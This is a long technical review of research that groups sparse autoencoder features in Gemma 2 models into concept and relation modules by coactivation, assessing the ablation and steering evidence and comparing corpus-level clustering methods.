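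### Joining components by union

For translation and verbs, Deng and colleagues found no single component that gave such clear results. They suggest that these tasks may combine concepts and relations in more complex ways. They therefore represented each concept or relation by the union of the features in several components that seemed relevant and had a strong effect.

For the Spanish translation of "love", ablating the combined word components removed "Amor" (41%) from the top tokens. Mostly quotation marks and Spanish articles replaced it, none above 6%. The model still seems to be starting an answer in Spanish, but with no particular translation likely to follow. This result is weaker than Madrid at 39%, because an article could precede almost any noun. Ablating the language components instead produced the English word "Love" at 42%.

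When the model had to translate "red" into German without the German components, its top tokens were "red" and "Red", but Spanish "rojo" and French "rouge" also appeared. The model still seems to represent the translation task, but no longer the target language.

For verbs, the results depend on the relation. With the components for "break" ablated, the model's top answer for the word's first letter was "T" (40%), followed by "C" and "A", so it still gave a letter, but no longer the right one. With the first-letter components ablated instead, it gave "K", "E" and "A", which all occur later in "break". Deng and colleagues infer that these components represent first letters specifically. This is less clear for "like", where the top answer was "A", which is not in the word.

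The paper also reports that ablating relation components made the model repeat the input word. This happened in its capitalization example, where "break" became the top token at 20%. But in the example asking for the past tense of "break", the top token was "Past" at only 8.7%, followed by single letters and a bracket. This suggests that the ablation disrupted the answer in general, rather than removing only the past tense.

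A union is a sensible choice when a concept has two strong components, as "love" does. But it gives the researcher much more freedom. Five strong components can form 26 different unions of two or more, and Deng and colleagues don't give a precise criterion for judging whether a component is relevant. Adding a component often makes the ablation stronger even if it doesn't belong with the others, so a strong effect from the union is weak evidence that the extra component fits.

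### Intersecting components across prompts

The next question is whether a group recurs when the other half of the question changes. For country facts and translation, Deng and colleagues define each module as an intersection, which keeps only the features that occur in every relevant prompt. If $C_{\text{China, capital}}$ is the set of features selected for China in the capital prompt, the China module is

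$$M_{\text{China}} = C_{\text{China, capital}} \cap C_{\text{China, currency}} \cap C_{\text{China, language}}$$

Similarly, the module for capital cities contains the features that the capital components share across all ten countries.

Intersecting the components from different prompts removes features tied to one answer. A feature for Beijing might join the China component in the capital prompt, but would probably be missing from the currency prompt. The remaining features may no longer form a connected graph, but ablation only requires a list of features.

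In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues call most of the components "remarkably consistent" across contexts. They report, for example, that the China components from the capital and currency prompts are identical, and that the language components from the China and Nigeria prompts contain exactly the same features.

The second example is less impressive than it seems, because attention in Gemma 2 2B can use only the current token and earlier ones. The ten capital prompts are identical until the final country name, so every feature has identical activations across them until that point. In a 32-token prompt, only the activations on the last two tokens can differ.

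A feature for "city", active once in each sentence, therefore has the same activations in all ten prompts, so it will correlate with the same features and join much the same component each time. The features most likely to change are those active on the final "is", but even for those, three of the four sentences are the same in every prompt. The ten prompts provide far less evidence about a relation module than ten independent tests would. The same is true of the language modules in the translation task, where the eleven word prompts differ only at the end.

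The evidence for country modules is better because the capital, currency and language prompts differ from the first sentence on. However, all three list the same countries in the same order.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives a reason to try more varied contexts. It finds that the set of active SAE features, taken as a whole, is unstable when an adjective modifies a noun, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. This result covers only one kind of change and may not carry over to paraphrases. But the prompts in the coactivation study don't vary the adjectives attached to a noun, and it would be easy to compare the features for "China" with those for "modern China".

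A recurring set of features may also have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same active feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes to the logits. They used three types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, but only at layer 12. The changes rarely followed one consistent direction. Features for factual attributes had more structured effects than features for operations such as copying, but even these effects usually spread over several directions. Some variation is desirable, because ablating China should lower "Beijing" in one question and "Yuan" in another. Researchers who find the same features in two prompts therefore still have to check the answers in each context.

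### What "a handful of prompts" means

The abstract says that the method needs "just a handful of prompts". Counting by module gives a clearer picture:

| Task | Concepts × relations | Total prompts | Prompts per concept module | Prompts per relation module |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country facts | 10 × 3 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Word translation | 11 × 3 | 33 | 3 | 11 |
| Verb transformation | 8 × 5 | 40 | 1 | 1 |

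Each country or translated word therefore has only three prompts, which is very little data. By comparison, Hoang and colleagues looked for features that recur in a translation task across 50,000 examples, spread over 1,000 different sets of instructions and solved examples. They did this to separate features for the operation from features for incidental words in one prompt, and found between 14 and 27 features, depending on the SAE.

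Deng and colleagues dropped the intersection rule for the verb task, which is the only reason the verb row looks the most economical. They kept separate modules for each combination of verb and relation because this "maximized steering performance". The module for "like" therefore differs between the capitalization prompt and the first-letter prompt, although the two versions share most of their features. Instead of 13 modules (eight verbs and five relations), the task can have up to 80, two for each of its 40 prompts.

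This weakens the claim of context consistency for verbs. Deng and colleagues report that many verb components did recur across prompts, but their steering experiments did not require them to. A module for "break" taken from the past-tense prompt could include features that specifically help produce "broke". It might work well for past-tense questions without representing the verb in general.

### The problem with choosing by hand

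For country facts, the researchers selected a single component by its changed tokens, then intersected the selections across prompts. For translation, they took unions and then intersections, and for verbs they took only unions. Each choice is reasonable, but using different rules makes the results harder to interpret, because the researchers could have tried another rule if one had failed on a task, and readers wouldn't know how many they tried.

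Choosing whichever rule steers best also raises the reported success rate. Suppose three rules each have a true success rate of 50%, and we test each on 100 independent trials. The best of the three will score about 54% on average by chance. A gain of about 4 points is too small to explain the country results, where steering worked in at least 90% of trials. Steering also mostly failed on verbs even with a rule chosen for its performance, so choosing the rule this way couldn't produce success everywhere.

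A more serious concern is that the selected components may not represent the concept or relation they were chosen to stand for. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) point out in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* that changing a behaviour through a feature doesn't show that the feature represents the reasoning behind it. A feature that makes a model reconsider its answer might detect uncertainty, or it might only make the word "Wait" more likely. If researchers choose verb components by how well they steer, successful steering isn't independent evidence that those components represent verbs.

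*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) objects more broadly that causal interpretations of models are often unfalsifiable and break down when the context shifts. This objection applies only partly to the coactivation study, because Deng and colleagues test steering on differently worded questions without solved examples. However, it is unclear how separate these questions were from the selection of components. Deng and colleagues say they used the questions in both the ablation and the steering experiments, and the reported ablation outputs support this. Before any ablation, the capitalized form "Break" has a probability of only 22%, which would be strangely low after three solved examples. If the researchers used these outputs to choose components, the test questions influenced the choice.

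Deng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that components have to be selected by hand. They say that extracting the components is fully automatic, which was their main aim, and that picking the right ones afterwards was "relatively simple", with only minor variations between tasks. This is a fair defence of the extraction method, but manual selection was also one of their reasons for keeping the datasets small, so it limits the method in practice.

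### A fixed rule and how to test it

They also propose an automatic rule for future work:

1. Extract the components for each combination of a concept and a relation.
2. Ablate each component and sort them by KL divergence.
3. For each concept, find the most impactful components that overlap across all of its prompts. Do the same for each relation.
4. Take the intersection of those components as the module.

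This rule doesn't use feature descriptions or require anyone to read the changed answers. With about 70 components per prompt, ranking all of them for the existing 103 prompts would take roughly 7,200 short runs of the model. But the rule isn't yet precise enough to program, because it has no set number of "most impactful" components and no minimum overlap.

One simple way to choose the components for a concept or relation is to combine the top $m$ components of each prompt into a pool, then intersect the pools. For "love", the Spanish pool would contain the two "love" components and the Spanish component. The French and German pools would contain the "love" components and the component for their own language. Intersecting these three pools leaves mostly the features for "love". Intersecting the Spanish pools for all eleven words leaves mostly the features for Spanish.

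Setting $m$ somewhat too high should do little harm, because an irrelevant component is unlikely to appear in every pool. With $m = 4$, the rule would keep all three capitalization components for "hide" and the one for the verb. But some features may appear in every prompt of a task and would end up in every module. Subtracting the features shared by all the pools could remove them.

To test such a rule fairly, researchers would choose $m$ using only some of the data, such as five countries, then apply the rule unchanged to the other five countries, the translated words and the verbs. They should also decide in advance what counts as success. For an ablated country, success could mean that the top answer becomes the capital of a different country. The final questions should use wording that was not used in selection.

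Because the prompts for a relation module are nearly identical, each country's prompt should also have different solved examples in a different order. Keeping only the features that appear in all ten prompts might then be too strict. If a relevant feature has an independent 90% chance of appearing in each prompt, it has only a 35% chance of appearing in all ten. Requiring it in at least eight raises its chance of being kept to 93%.

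It would also help to know how many features overlap by chance. The forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* compares its graphs with null controls and finds small modules that remain stable when the data is resampled. A similar control here would intersect the features from three prompts that share neither a country nor a relation, such as China's capital, France's currency and Japan's language. If these prompts shared nearly as many features as the three China prompts, the rule would mostly be finding features of the prompt format.

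## Comparing modules with single features, other tasks and other models

To steer the model, Deng and colleagues ablate a module that matches the question and amplify another in its place, such as Nigeria's instead of China's. A module could steer the model well merely because it contains one very good feature. They checked this with a baseline that ablates and amplifies only the most influential feature instead of the whole module. On the country facts, the baseline did worse, though not by a wide margin. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that fits what they amplified:

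| What the researchers steered | Trials | One feature | Whole module |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country | 270 | 83% | 96% |
| Relation | 60 | 83% | 93% |
| Country and relation together | 540 | 75% | 90% |

For countries, using the whole module cuts the failure rate from 17% to 4%. The relation result is weaker evidence because the gap is only about six trials, and all 60 trials involve the same three relation modules.

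One feature succeeds five times out of six, even though a concept takes up many. This is probably largely because a Nigeria feature amplified at layer 5 can activate Nigeria features at later layers through the residual stream. Ablating one feature benefits less from this, because other China features may still represent the country. A useful follow-up would ablate the whole China module but amplify only one Nigeria feature, then ablate only one China feature but amplify the whole Nigeria module. That would show whether the extra features matter more for removing the old answer or for producing the new one.

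### The comparison that is missing

The baseline shows that several features work better than one, but not that coactivation is a good way to pick them. Almost any sensible way of choosing twenty China features might also beat a single one. *REINS* (2026), a paper on steering refusals, prefers a method that edits features across layers, on the grounds that editing one feature is too small a change for a signal spread over many. That is a reason to use more features, however they are found.

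To test the graph itself, we would need equally many features chosen without it. Random features are the obvious control, but matching their number isn't enough, since some features contribute far more to the residual stream than others. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which tests whether a model's written reasoning reflects its computation, matches the size of the contribution instead. It adds random features to a control set $R$ until

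$$\big|\, \|D(a_R)\| - \|D(a_M)\| \,\big| \le \tau\, \|D(a_M)\|$$

Here $M$ is the set under test, $D(a)$ is the vector the decoder produces from a set's activations, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. If ablating $M$ removes a vector of length 40 and $\tau$ is 5%, ablating the control must remove a vector of length 38 to 42. For a module that spans many layers, the match would have to hold at each layer.

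*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows the value of such a control. Steering a model with three related features produced a particular pattern of placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions. The control used unrelated triples of nearly the same combined length, at the same strength. None of the reported triples produced the pattern, even though one of them degraded 54% of the completions, compared with 4% for the original three. The effect was therefore small but specific to the chosen features, and general damage couldn't account for it.

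However, random features can be too weak a control. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) ablated individual features in Gemma 2 2B and other configurations, and used random features with similar activation at the same positions as controls. In at least 99.96% of the control ablations, the rank of the relevant token stayed within a factor of two of its original value. Random features can also have little effect when many are ablated together. In Gemma 2 9B, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) measured an effect of 0.219 from ablating 1,600 selected features and 0.015 from 1,600 random ones. Ablating a China module would almost certainly have a larger effect than ablating random features, so we would learn little about the graph from that comparison.

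A better control would be a set of features chosen in the same way as the module but without the correlations. For the China module, one could take the strongest sparse features at the token "China" in each layer, keeping the same number per layer as the module. If these steered as well as the module, the graph would have added nothing beyond the choice of token. A second control could rank all candidate features by their individual effect and keep the top $n$. This would take more computation, but only about one short run per candidate. Each control would also need its own steering strength, since Deng and colleagues tuned the strength for the modules.

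I suspect the first control comes close for countries, but we can't tell from the published experiments. For relations, it is less obvious which token to use, so the graph may help more there.

### Other ways to choose a group

Work published in 2026 suggests that the choice of group matters, though these papers select features from large datasets and don't test coactivation graphs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) starts from the common practice of scoring each feature separately and keeping the top $k$. On Gemma 2 2B, Liu, Wang and Zou kept the best 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of these sets steered the model better than the top 100 features did.

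Measurement noise would put some of the 32 draws ahead of the top 100 even if all the sets were equally good, so this result is weaker evidence against the top 100 than it seems. Still, a matched comparison for modules should report many control sets, because a single lucky or unlucky draw could mislead.

Liu and colleagues then added features whose directions resemble those of high-scoring features, giving less weight to weaker resemblances. Across twelve comparisons on Gemma 2 2B, this raised the success rate by 0.02 to 4.2 percentage points, with gains below 1.2 points in ten of them. Similarity of direction can still link features that coactivation misses, such as those for lowercase and uppercase "l".

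Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features with regard to what is already in the group. The method compares how often each feature is active in two sets of text. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_{A,i}$ in one and $p_{B,i}$ in the other, the difference between them is

$$j_i = H\!\left(\frac{p_{A,i}+p_{B,i}}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p_{A,i}) + H(p_{B,i})}{2}$$

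where $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. The result is zero if the feature is equally common in both sets. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0 it is about 0.31 bits, and it reaches 1 bit if the feature is always active in one set and never in the other. The algorithm adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that it predicts will bring the total difference from the target text down furthest, given the features already selected.

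Under this rule, a second feature that duplicates the first adds little. The coactivation method does nearly the opposite by grouping features whose activations duplicate one another. Collecting duplicates is useful for ablation, because any copy left in place may preserve the answer, but duplicates may be mostly redundant for amplification.

Morise steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives, using between 10,000 and 16,000 examples of each. In evaluations by a language model, the method beat another SAE-based approach on six of the seven kinds in Llama and on most of them in Gemma 2 9B. So selecting features jointly can improve steering, but this result took several thousand times as much data as Deng and colleagues use for a country.

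Coactivation also works for grouping neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) splits MLP activations into sparse combinations of neurons that are active together. Its features steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than SAE features and a strong supervised baseline did. This makes coactivation a plausible signal for finding useful groups, but a method that begins with an SAE may not need one, since neurons can be grouped directly.

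### Do modules leave other tasks alone?

A module that represents China should have little effect on a question about the past tense of "break". Deng and colleagues tested this by ablating modules from one task and measuring accuracy on the others. The model answers every test question correctly without ablation, so any drop in accuracy is due to the ablation.

Ablating country modules left accuracy on the other tasks between 93% and 100%. Ablating verb modules reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on the verb task itself. The country results support the published abstract's claim that modules remain specific, but ablating the verb modules harmed translation almost as much as the verb task. An appendix more cautiously describes the verb components as less reliable or specific than the others.

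The good result for countries is also easier to achieve than it looks, because ablating an inactive feature has no direct effect, and few of the sparse features for China are likely to be active in a question about the Spanish word for "cat". A question about a neighbouring country would be a harder test. For example, the model should still name Tokyo as the capital of Japan when the China module is ablated.

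By the same reasoning, the verb modules must contain features that are active on questions about countries and translations. The SAEs' reconstruction error can't explain the damage, because the runs with ablated country modules lose that error too. These features may represent the form of the question or some general part of answering it. The selection rules could be partly responsible, because Deng and colleagues dropped the intersection rule for verbs, and without it features specific to one sentence pattern could remain. Some verb relation modules are also relatively large, and a larger module is more likely to include features that other tasks need.

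The features responsible would be easy to find by running the country questions and listing which verb-module features are active. If removing those features from the modules also eliminated the modules' effect on verbs, the modules probably never represented verbs in particular.

### Where in the model the modules begin

Eight of the ten country modules begin in the first layer. China's extends through nearly all the layers, while Nigeria's lies mostly in the early and middle ones. The modules for capitals, currencies and languages all begin at layer 14 or later. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concrete things in early layers and abstract relations in later ones.

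The early start could have a simpler cause. At the first layer, the residual stream still mostly holds information about the current token. "China" is a single token, so an SAE can have a feature for that word before the model has computed anything about the country. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablating features tied to a single token did more damage than ablating their matched controls, in a test on 2,626 pairs from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. A first-layer feature can therefore affect the answer even if it represents only the word.

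A module for South Korea would help distinguish these explanations. Neither "South" nor "Korea" alone identifies the country, so a feature for South Korea has to combine two tokens. If that module began a few layers later than China's, the starting layer would partly reflect how the tokenizer divides the name.

Token identity doesn't explain why relation modules start late, though. The word "currency" is also in the prompt, and the first-layer SAE could easily have a feature for it. Perhaps such features do form components, but ablating them changes little because the model can also infer the relation from the solved examples. The components with a strong effect would then come later and be active near the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. In that case, relations would appear before layer 14 but only become hard to replace there. Listing the tokens on which each relation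 module is active would partly test this.

The first preprint, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also claimed in its abstract that features in later layers of a relation module tend to have a stronger effect. It based this on the three country relations, by ablating each feature and fitting a line to the features' KL divergences against their layers. The later version covers more tasks and finds the opposite trend for the translation languages and for capitalization, so the claim doesn't hold for relations in general.

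Where the trend appears, it doesn't necessarily mean that later features represent the relation better. After an early ablation, more layers remain that could restore what was lost. Features also contribute vectors of different lengths, and removing a longer vector tends to have a larger effect. Dividing each effect by the length of the vector removed would make the layers easier to compare.

### A larger model

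Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiments on Gemma 2 9B. Steering succeeded in 93% of trials for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both together, so the method isn't confined to the 2B model. But this is a modest test of generality, because the two models belong to the same family, use SAEs from the same collection and were tested on the same questions. The paper reports no 9B results for translation and verbs, the two harder tasks.

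The 92% figure also needs checking. The preprint lists steering success rates for 30 combinations of a country and a fact, and 28 of the 30 are identical for the two models. Most of the identical rates are 100%, which is unremarkable, but six lower rates also match exactly, including 2 out of 18 for Russia's currency and 13 out of 18 for Japan's. This many exact matches look more like a copying error than a result of shared weaknesses. The published version changes the smaller model's rates for Japan and Russia but keeps the larger model's. The separate country and relation results don't show this pattern, so they seem safer to rely on.

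### Animals and transcoders

Deng and colleagues also tried a task about the taxonomic class, order and family of 26 animals. They left it out of the main results because Gemma 2 2B couldn't answer all the questions correctly even before steering, and steering worked poorly. An animal's component for the class question was generally contained in its component for the order question, which was contained in the one for the family question, so more specific questions seemed to add features to a shared core.

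Defining modules by intersection has a drawback when sets are nested like this. If $A \subset B \subset C$, the intersection of all three is just $A$, so an animal's module would keep the features for its class but lose those that the more specific questions require.

They then compared the animals' family components using Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of two components' combined features that they don't share. Two components with 20 features each, 10 of them shared, have 30 distinct features in total, so their distance is 1 − 10/30, or about 0.67. Clustering the animals by this distance recovered their taxonomic classes very accurately, but made some notable mistakes at the level of order and family.

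I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the recovered classes. Animals may share features because their names share words, and one of the animals, the angelfish, has "fish" in its name. Similar animals may also share many active features whether or not those features are grouped by correlation. Clustering the animals by all the sparse features active at their names would show how much the components add.

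Results were much poorer with transcoders. Deng and colleagues tried to switch the target language in the translation task. For some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the strongest features without changing the answer. They found components with a causal effect for only seven of the eleven words. The looser settings for transcoders (a correlation cutoff of 0.7 and no density filter) produced large, overlapping components, so the researchers kept only the features unique to each language. Even after they tuned the steering strength, the success rate was 27%, compared with 98% for language steering with SAEs.

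Deng and colleagues attribute the failure at least partly to information in the transcoders' error term. Another likely reason is that a transcoder covers only what one MLP adds, so ablating its features leaves the rest of the residual stream in place, including the original word "Spanish" and anything that attention has moved. It would also make sense for adjacent layers to correlate less, because one MLP's output isn't carried into the next MLP's output the way the residual stream is carried from layer to layer. Still, when they inspected the components, they found the causal language features that Hanna and colleagues had identified in an earlier demonstration, though coactivation didn't find enough relevant features to control the answer reliably.

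### Replications and related uses

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication. It is unclear how well the method works with newer dictionaries such as Gemma Scope 2. The paper's transcoder appendix mentions "Gemma Scope 2 2B" but cites the 2024 release, so the name probably refers to the original Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies a similar procedure to a driving model. It starts with 384 SAE features from one block of the model and keeps the 258 that are active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes. Like Deng and colleagues, it links features that tend to be active together and takes connected components. It also varies the correlation cutoff. At 0.20, far below the cutoff in the language-model study, 238 of the features form a single cluster.

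*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) grouped features in Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on single-cell data. It found 141 coactivation modules in Geneformer, with recognisable subjects such as the cell cycle and immune signalling. But only 2–3% of the features at any layer matched a feature in the adjacent layer. If features in adjacent layers also have dissimilar activations, a graph that links only neighbouring layers would split into disconnected pieces. The study avoids this by grouping features within each layer, using their activity over a large dataset instead of a single input.

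## Clustering features over a large corpus instead

The main alternative to grouping features from one prompt is to record which features are active together across many thousands of texts. A corpus contains the contrasts that Deng and colleagues had to build into their solved examples, so nobody has to pick a concept in advance. But this method takes far more computation, and features can occur together for reasons that have little to do with shared meaning.

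### Measuring coactivation with on/off features

Corpus studies often ignore how strongly a feature is active and record only whether its activation exceeds a threshold. The phi coefficient measures how closely two such on/off features are correlated. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, used it to group SAE features. Let $a$ be the number of passages in which both features are active, $b$ the number in which only the first is, $c$ the number in which only the second is, and $d$ the number in which neither is. The coefficient is

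$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose a China feature and a Beijing feature have these counts over 10,000 passages:

| | Beijing active | Beijing inactive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| China active | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| China inactive | 20 | 9,880 | 9,900 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Then

$$\phi = \frac{60 \times 9{,}880 - 40 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 80 \times 9{,}920}} \approx 0.67$$

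Phi is the Pearson correlation of two series of ones and zeros, so it is the same measure as in the prompt graph, except that it ignores activation strengths. For rare features, it is close to the geometric mean of two proportions. Here, 60% of the China passages also activate the Beijing feature and 75% of the Beijing passages also activate the China feature, and √(0.6 × 0.75) is again about 0.67.

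Li and colleagues also tried other measures. Jaccard similarity divides the number of passages with both features by the number with at least one. The overlap coefficient divides it by the count of the rarer feature. Simple matching is the share of passages in which the two features agree, including those in which neither is active. The measures can give very different results for the same pair (again with invented counts):

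| Pair of features | φ | Jaccard | Overlap | Simple matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| China (100 passages) and Beijing (80), 60 shared | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| China (100) and countries in general (1,000), 100 shared | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| China (100) and an unrelated feature (80), none shared | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

Simple matching is a poor choice for sparse features because they nearly always match by both being inactive. It even gives the unrelated pair a higher score than the China and country features. Phi can be low when one feature is much more common than the other. The China feature is never active without the country feature, but their φ is only 0.30 because the country feature is active in 900 other passages. A high cutoff for φ therefore favours groups of features that are about equally common.

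The threshold for counting a feature as active also matters. Li and colleagues count any feature as active when its activation is above 1, which is strict for a feature that peaks at 2 and lax for one that peaks at 80. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each feature its own threshold.

### Shared tokens and shared topics

If two features are active on the same word in a prompt and nowhere else, that prompt can't separate them, but a corpus often can because the word appears in different contexts. Suppose "China" occurs 1,000 times, 950 times for the country and 50 times for porcelain. A feature for the word is active on all 1,000 tokens. A feature for the country is active on 950 of them and on 450 other tokens, such as "PRC". Their correlation is about 0.80, so a cutoff of 0.9 would separate them. A feature for the last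 item in a list would be active on thousands of other words, and its correlation with the China features would be close to zero.

The problem doesn't disappear entirely, because most uses of "China" refer to the country. The features for the word and the country would still end up in the same cluster at the much lower cutoffs common in corpus studies.

Using a corpus also creates a new problem. If two features count as occurring together whenever they are active in the same passage, they can correlate just because they belong to the same topic. Suppose 2% of passages are trade news. A China feature is active in 60% of these and a tariff feature in 50%, while in all other passages the rates are 0.5% and 0.1%. Within each of the two kinds of passage, the features are independent. Over the whole corpus, φ is still about 0.43, even though trade passages that mention China are no more likely than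 other trade passages to mention tariffs. A graph with a cutoff of 0.35 would join the two features, and ablating the resulting group to remove China would remove tariffs too.

To find groups at this level, Li and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large collection of text and code, and used an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 12. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens. They then applied spectral clustering, which divides the features into a preset number of groups while cutting as few strong links as possible. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

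These three groups closely follow document type and average more than 5,000 features each. They are far too broad to serve as a China module, but they show how strongly topic and genre shape coactivation over long blocks.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether features that occur together also have similar decoder directions. They clustered the features again, by direction alone, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's group from its direction. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Of the five measures of co-occurrence they tried, phi gave the best match. These figures show that the relationship is real but not how strong it is, because with thousands of features even a weak relationship would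 be many standard deviations from chance.

Shorter windows reduce the correlation that comes from shared topics. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* first restricts the dictionary to one domain, then records which features are active in each sentence of a textbook and builds separate graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Comparing these graphs could help sort the links, because a link that appears only at chapter level is more likely to reflect a shared topic than one that is strong within sentences. Splitting the text by topic would also remove this correlation in the trade example, since φ would be zero both within trade news and within other text.

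### Features that need to be read as a group

Clarke and colleagues chose the strictest option, which is to count features together only when they are active on the same token. They linked features within one layer, weighted each link by Jaccard similarity, and removed weak links until the largest connected group had at most 200 features. Like Deng and colleagues, they ignored the beginning-of-sequence token in Gemma 2 2B.

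One of the resulting clusters, in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, has eight features for days of the week. Seven each represent one day. The eighth looks like a second Tuesday feature when examined alone, but in combination with the others it marks a day name without a space in front of it.

That feature also connects the rest of the cluster. The seven day features are unlikely to be active on the same token, but each is sometimes active with the eighth. Coactivation can therefore link features for alternatives, such as lowercase and uppercase "l", if another feature is active with each of them.

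Without such a feature, a cluster can miss a feature that belongs in it. A cluster in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B covers the words from "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for number words, and the feature for "one" matched it better than features in the cluster did. The cluster left it out because it rarely occurred with the others, so no change to the clustering rule would have recovered it.

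Another cluster, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, is active on the word "of" in phrases of quantity. One feature is active in all of these phrases, and others represent "some of" and "all of". The "some" feature is stronger than the "all" feature for "many of" and weaker for "almost all of". Because the meaning depends on the ratio between the features, raising each by the same proportion of its maximum, as Deng and colleagues do with modules, could blur the differences between these phrases. A module for a country may not have this problem, since its features presumably all indicate that country.

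Clarke and colleagues found these examples by searching Gemma's clusters of five to seven features for interpretable ones, so the examples don't show how common interpretable clusters are. They found Gemma's clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. They did not use ablation to test whether a cluster affects the model's answers.

### Parent and child features

An earlier approach arranges features in hierarchies. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding represents a whole abstract as a single vector, so two features co-occurred if both were active on the same abstract.

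They divided each co-occurrence count by the frequency of one of the two features and discarded values below 0.1. From the remaining links they kept a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links without forming a loop. They directed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. A "feature family" was a broad parent with the narrower children below it. To find overlapping families, they removed the parents and repeated the process.

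The typical family had five to seven features. In a real hierarchy, children should often occur with their parent but rarely with one another. In astrophysics, a parent and child occurred together about 7 to 12 times as often as two children did. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5, so the hierarchy was much less clear.

O'Neill and colleagues also changed the weight of whole feature families in search queries, which worked about as well as changing single features. Turning a family down worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but turning one up did not. They suggest that removing a topic requires suppressing all its narrower versions, while adding one doesn't require activating them all. The same could be true of modules, so a whole group may be more useful for ablating China than for amplifying Nigeria.

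A tree gives each feature at most one parent, which is too restrictive for a feature like Beijing, whose plausible parents include both China and capital cities. In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore let features have several parents. They warn that co-occurrence and redundancy can create false parent-child links, so they also require the child to improve the SAE's reconstruction beyond what its parents contribute.

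### How the cutoff changes the clusters

The driving-model study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, shows how much depends on the cutoff for drawing an edge. It calculates φ over 106,360 driving scenes and discards clusters with fewer than three features. Beforehand, it filters out 125 features that are active in under 0.5% of scenes and one that is active in more than 50%.

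The lower limit excludes very rare features because correlations between them are unreliable. Deng and colleagues have no such limit, and this one would exclude a China feature with a density of 0.05%. For a larger corpus, a minimum number of activations would make more sense. A feature with that density is active on 5,000 of ten million tokens, which is plenty for estimating a correlation.

| Cutoff for φ | Clustered features (of 258) | Clusters | Features in each cluster |
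|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.20 | 238 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 161 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 128 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

As the cutoff rises from 0.20 to 0.35, one giant cluster breaks into four, for slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. At 0.40 these four are still recognisable, but they lose between 15% and 33% of their features. A second clustering method, which needs no cutoff, gave 94.3% of the features the same label as the first method did at 0.35. This is good evidence that the four groups don't depend on one particular cutoff. A similar table for the China component would be just as useful.

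The clusters also identify the intended route in 98.3% of scenes, which is less surprising given that the route is one of the model's inputs. The study steers only individual features, so it doesn't show what the clusters do as groups.

### Neuron communities

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) come closest to doing over a corpus what Deng and colleagues do with a few prompts. They look for groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that extend across layers and recur across prompts, then test those groups by ablating them. Because they work with neurons, they don't need an SAE.

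They begin with ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen for particular behaviours. For each prompt, they estimate how much each neuron influences the model's most likely next token $\hat{y}$:

$$a = \left| h \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h} \right|$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation at the final token, and the derivative measures how sensitive the answer is to it. If the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, removing the neuron should change the log-probability by roughly 0.6. This is an approximation because the derivative can change as the activation falls. Shilov and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt.

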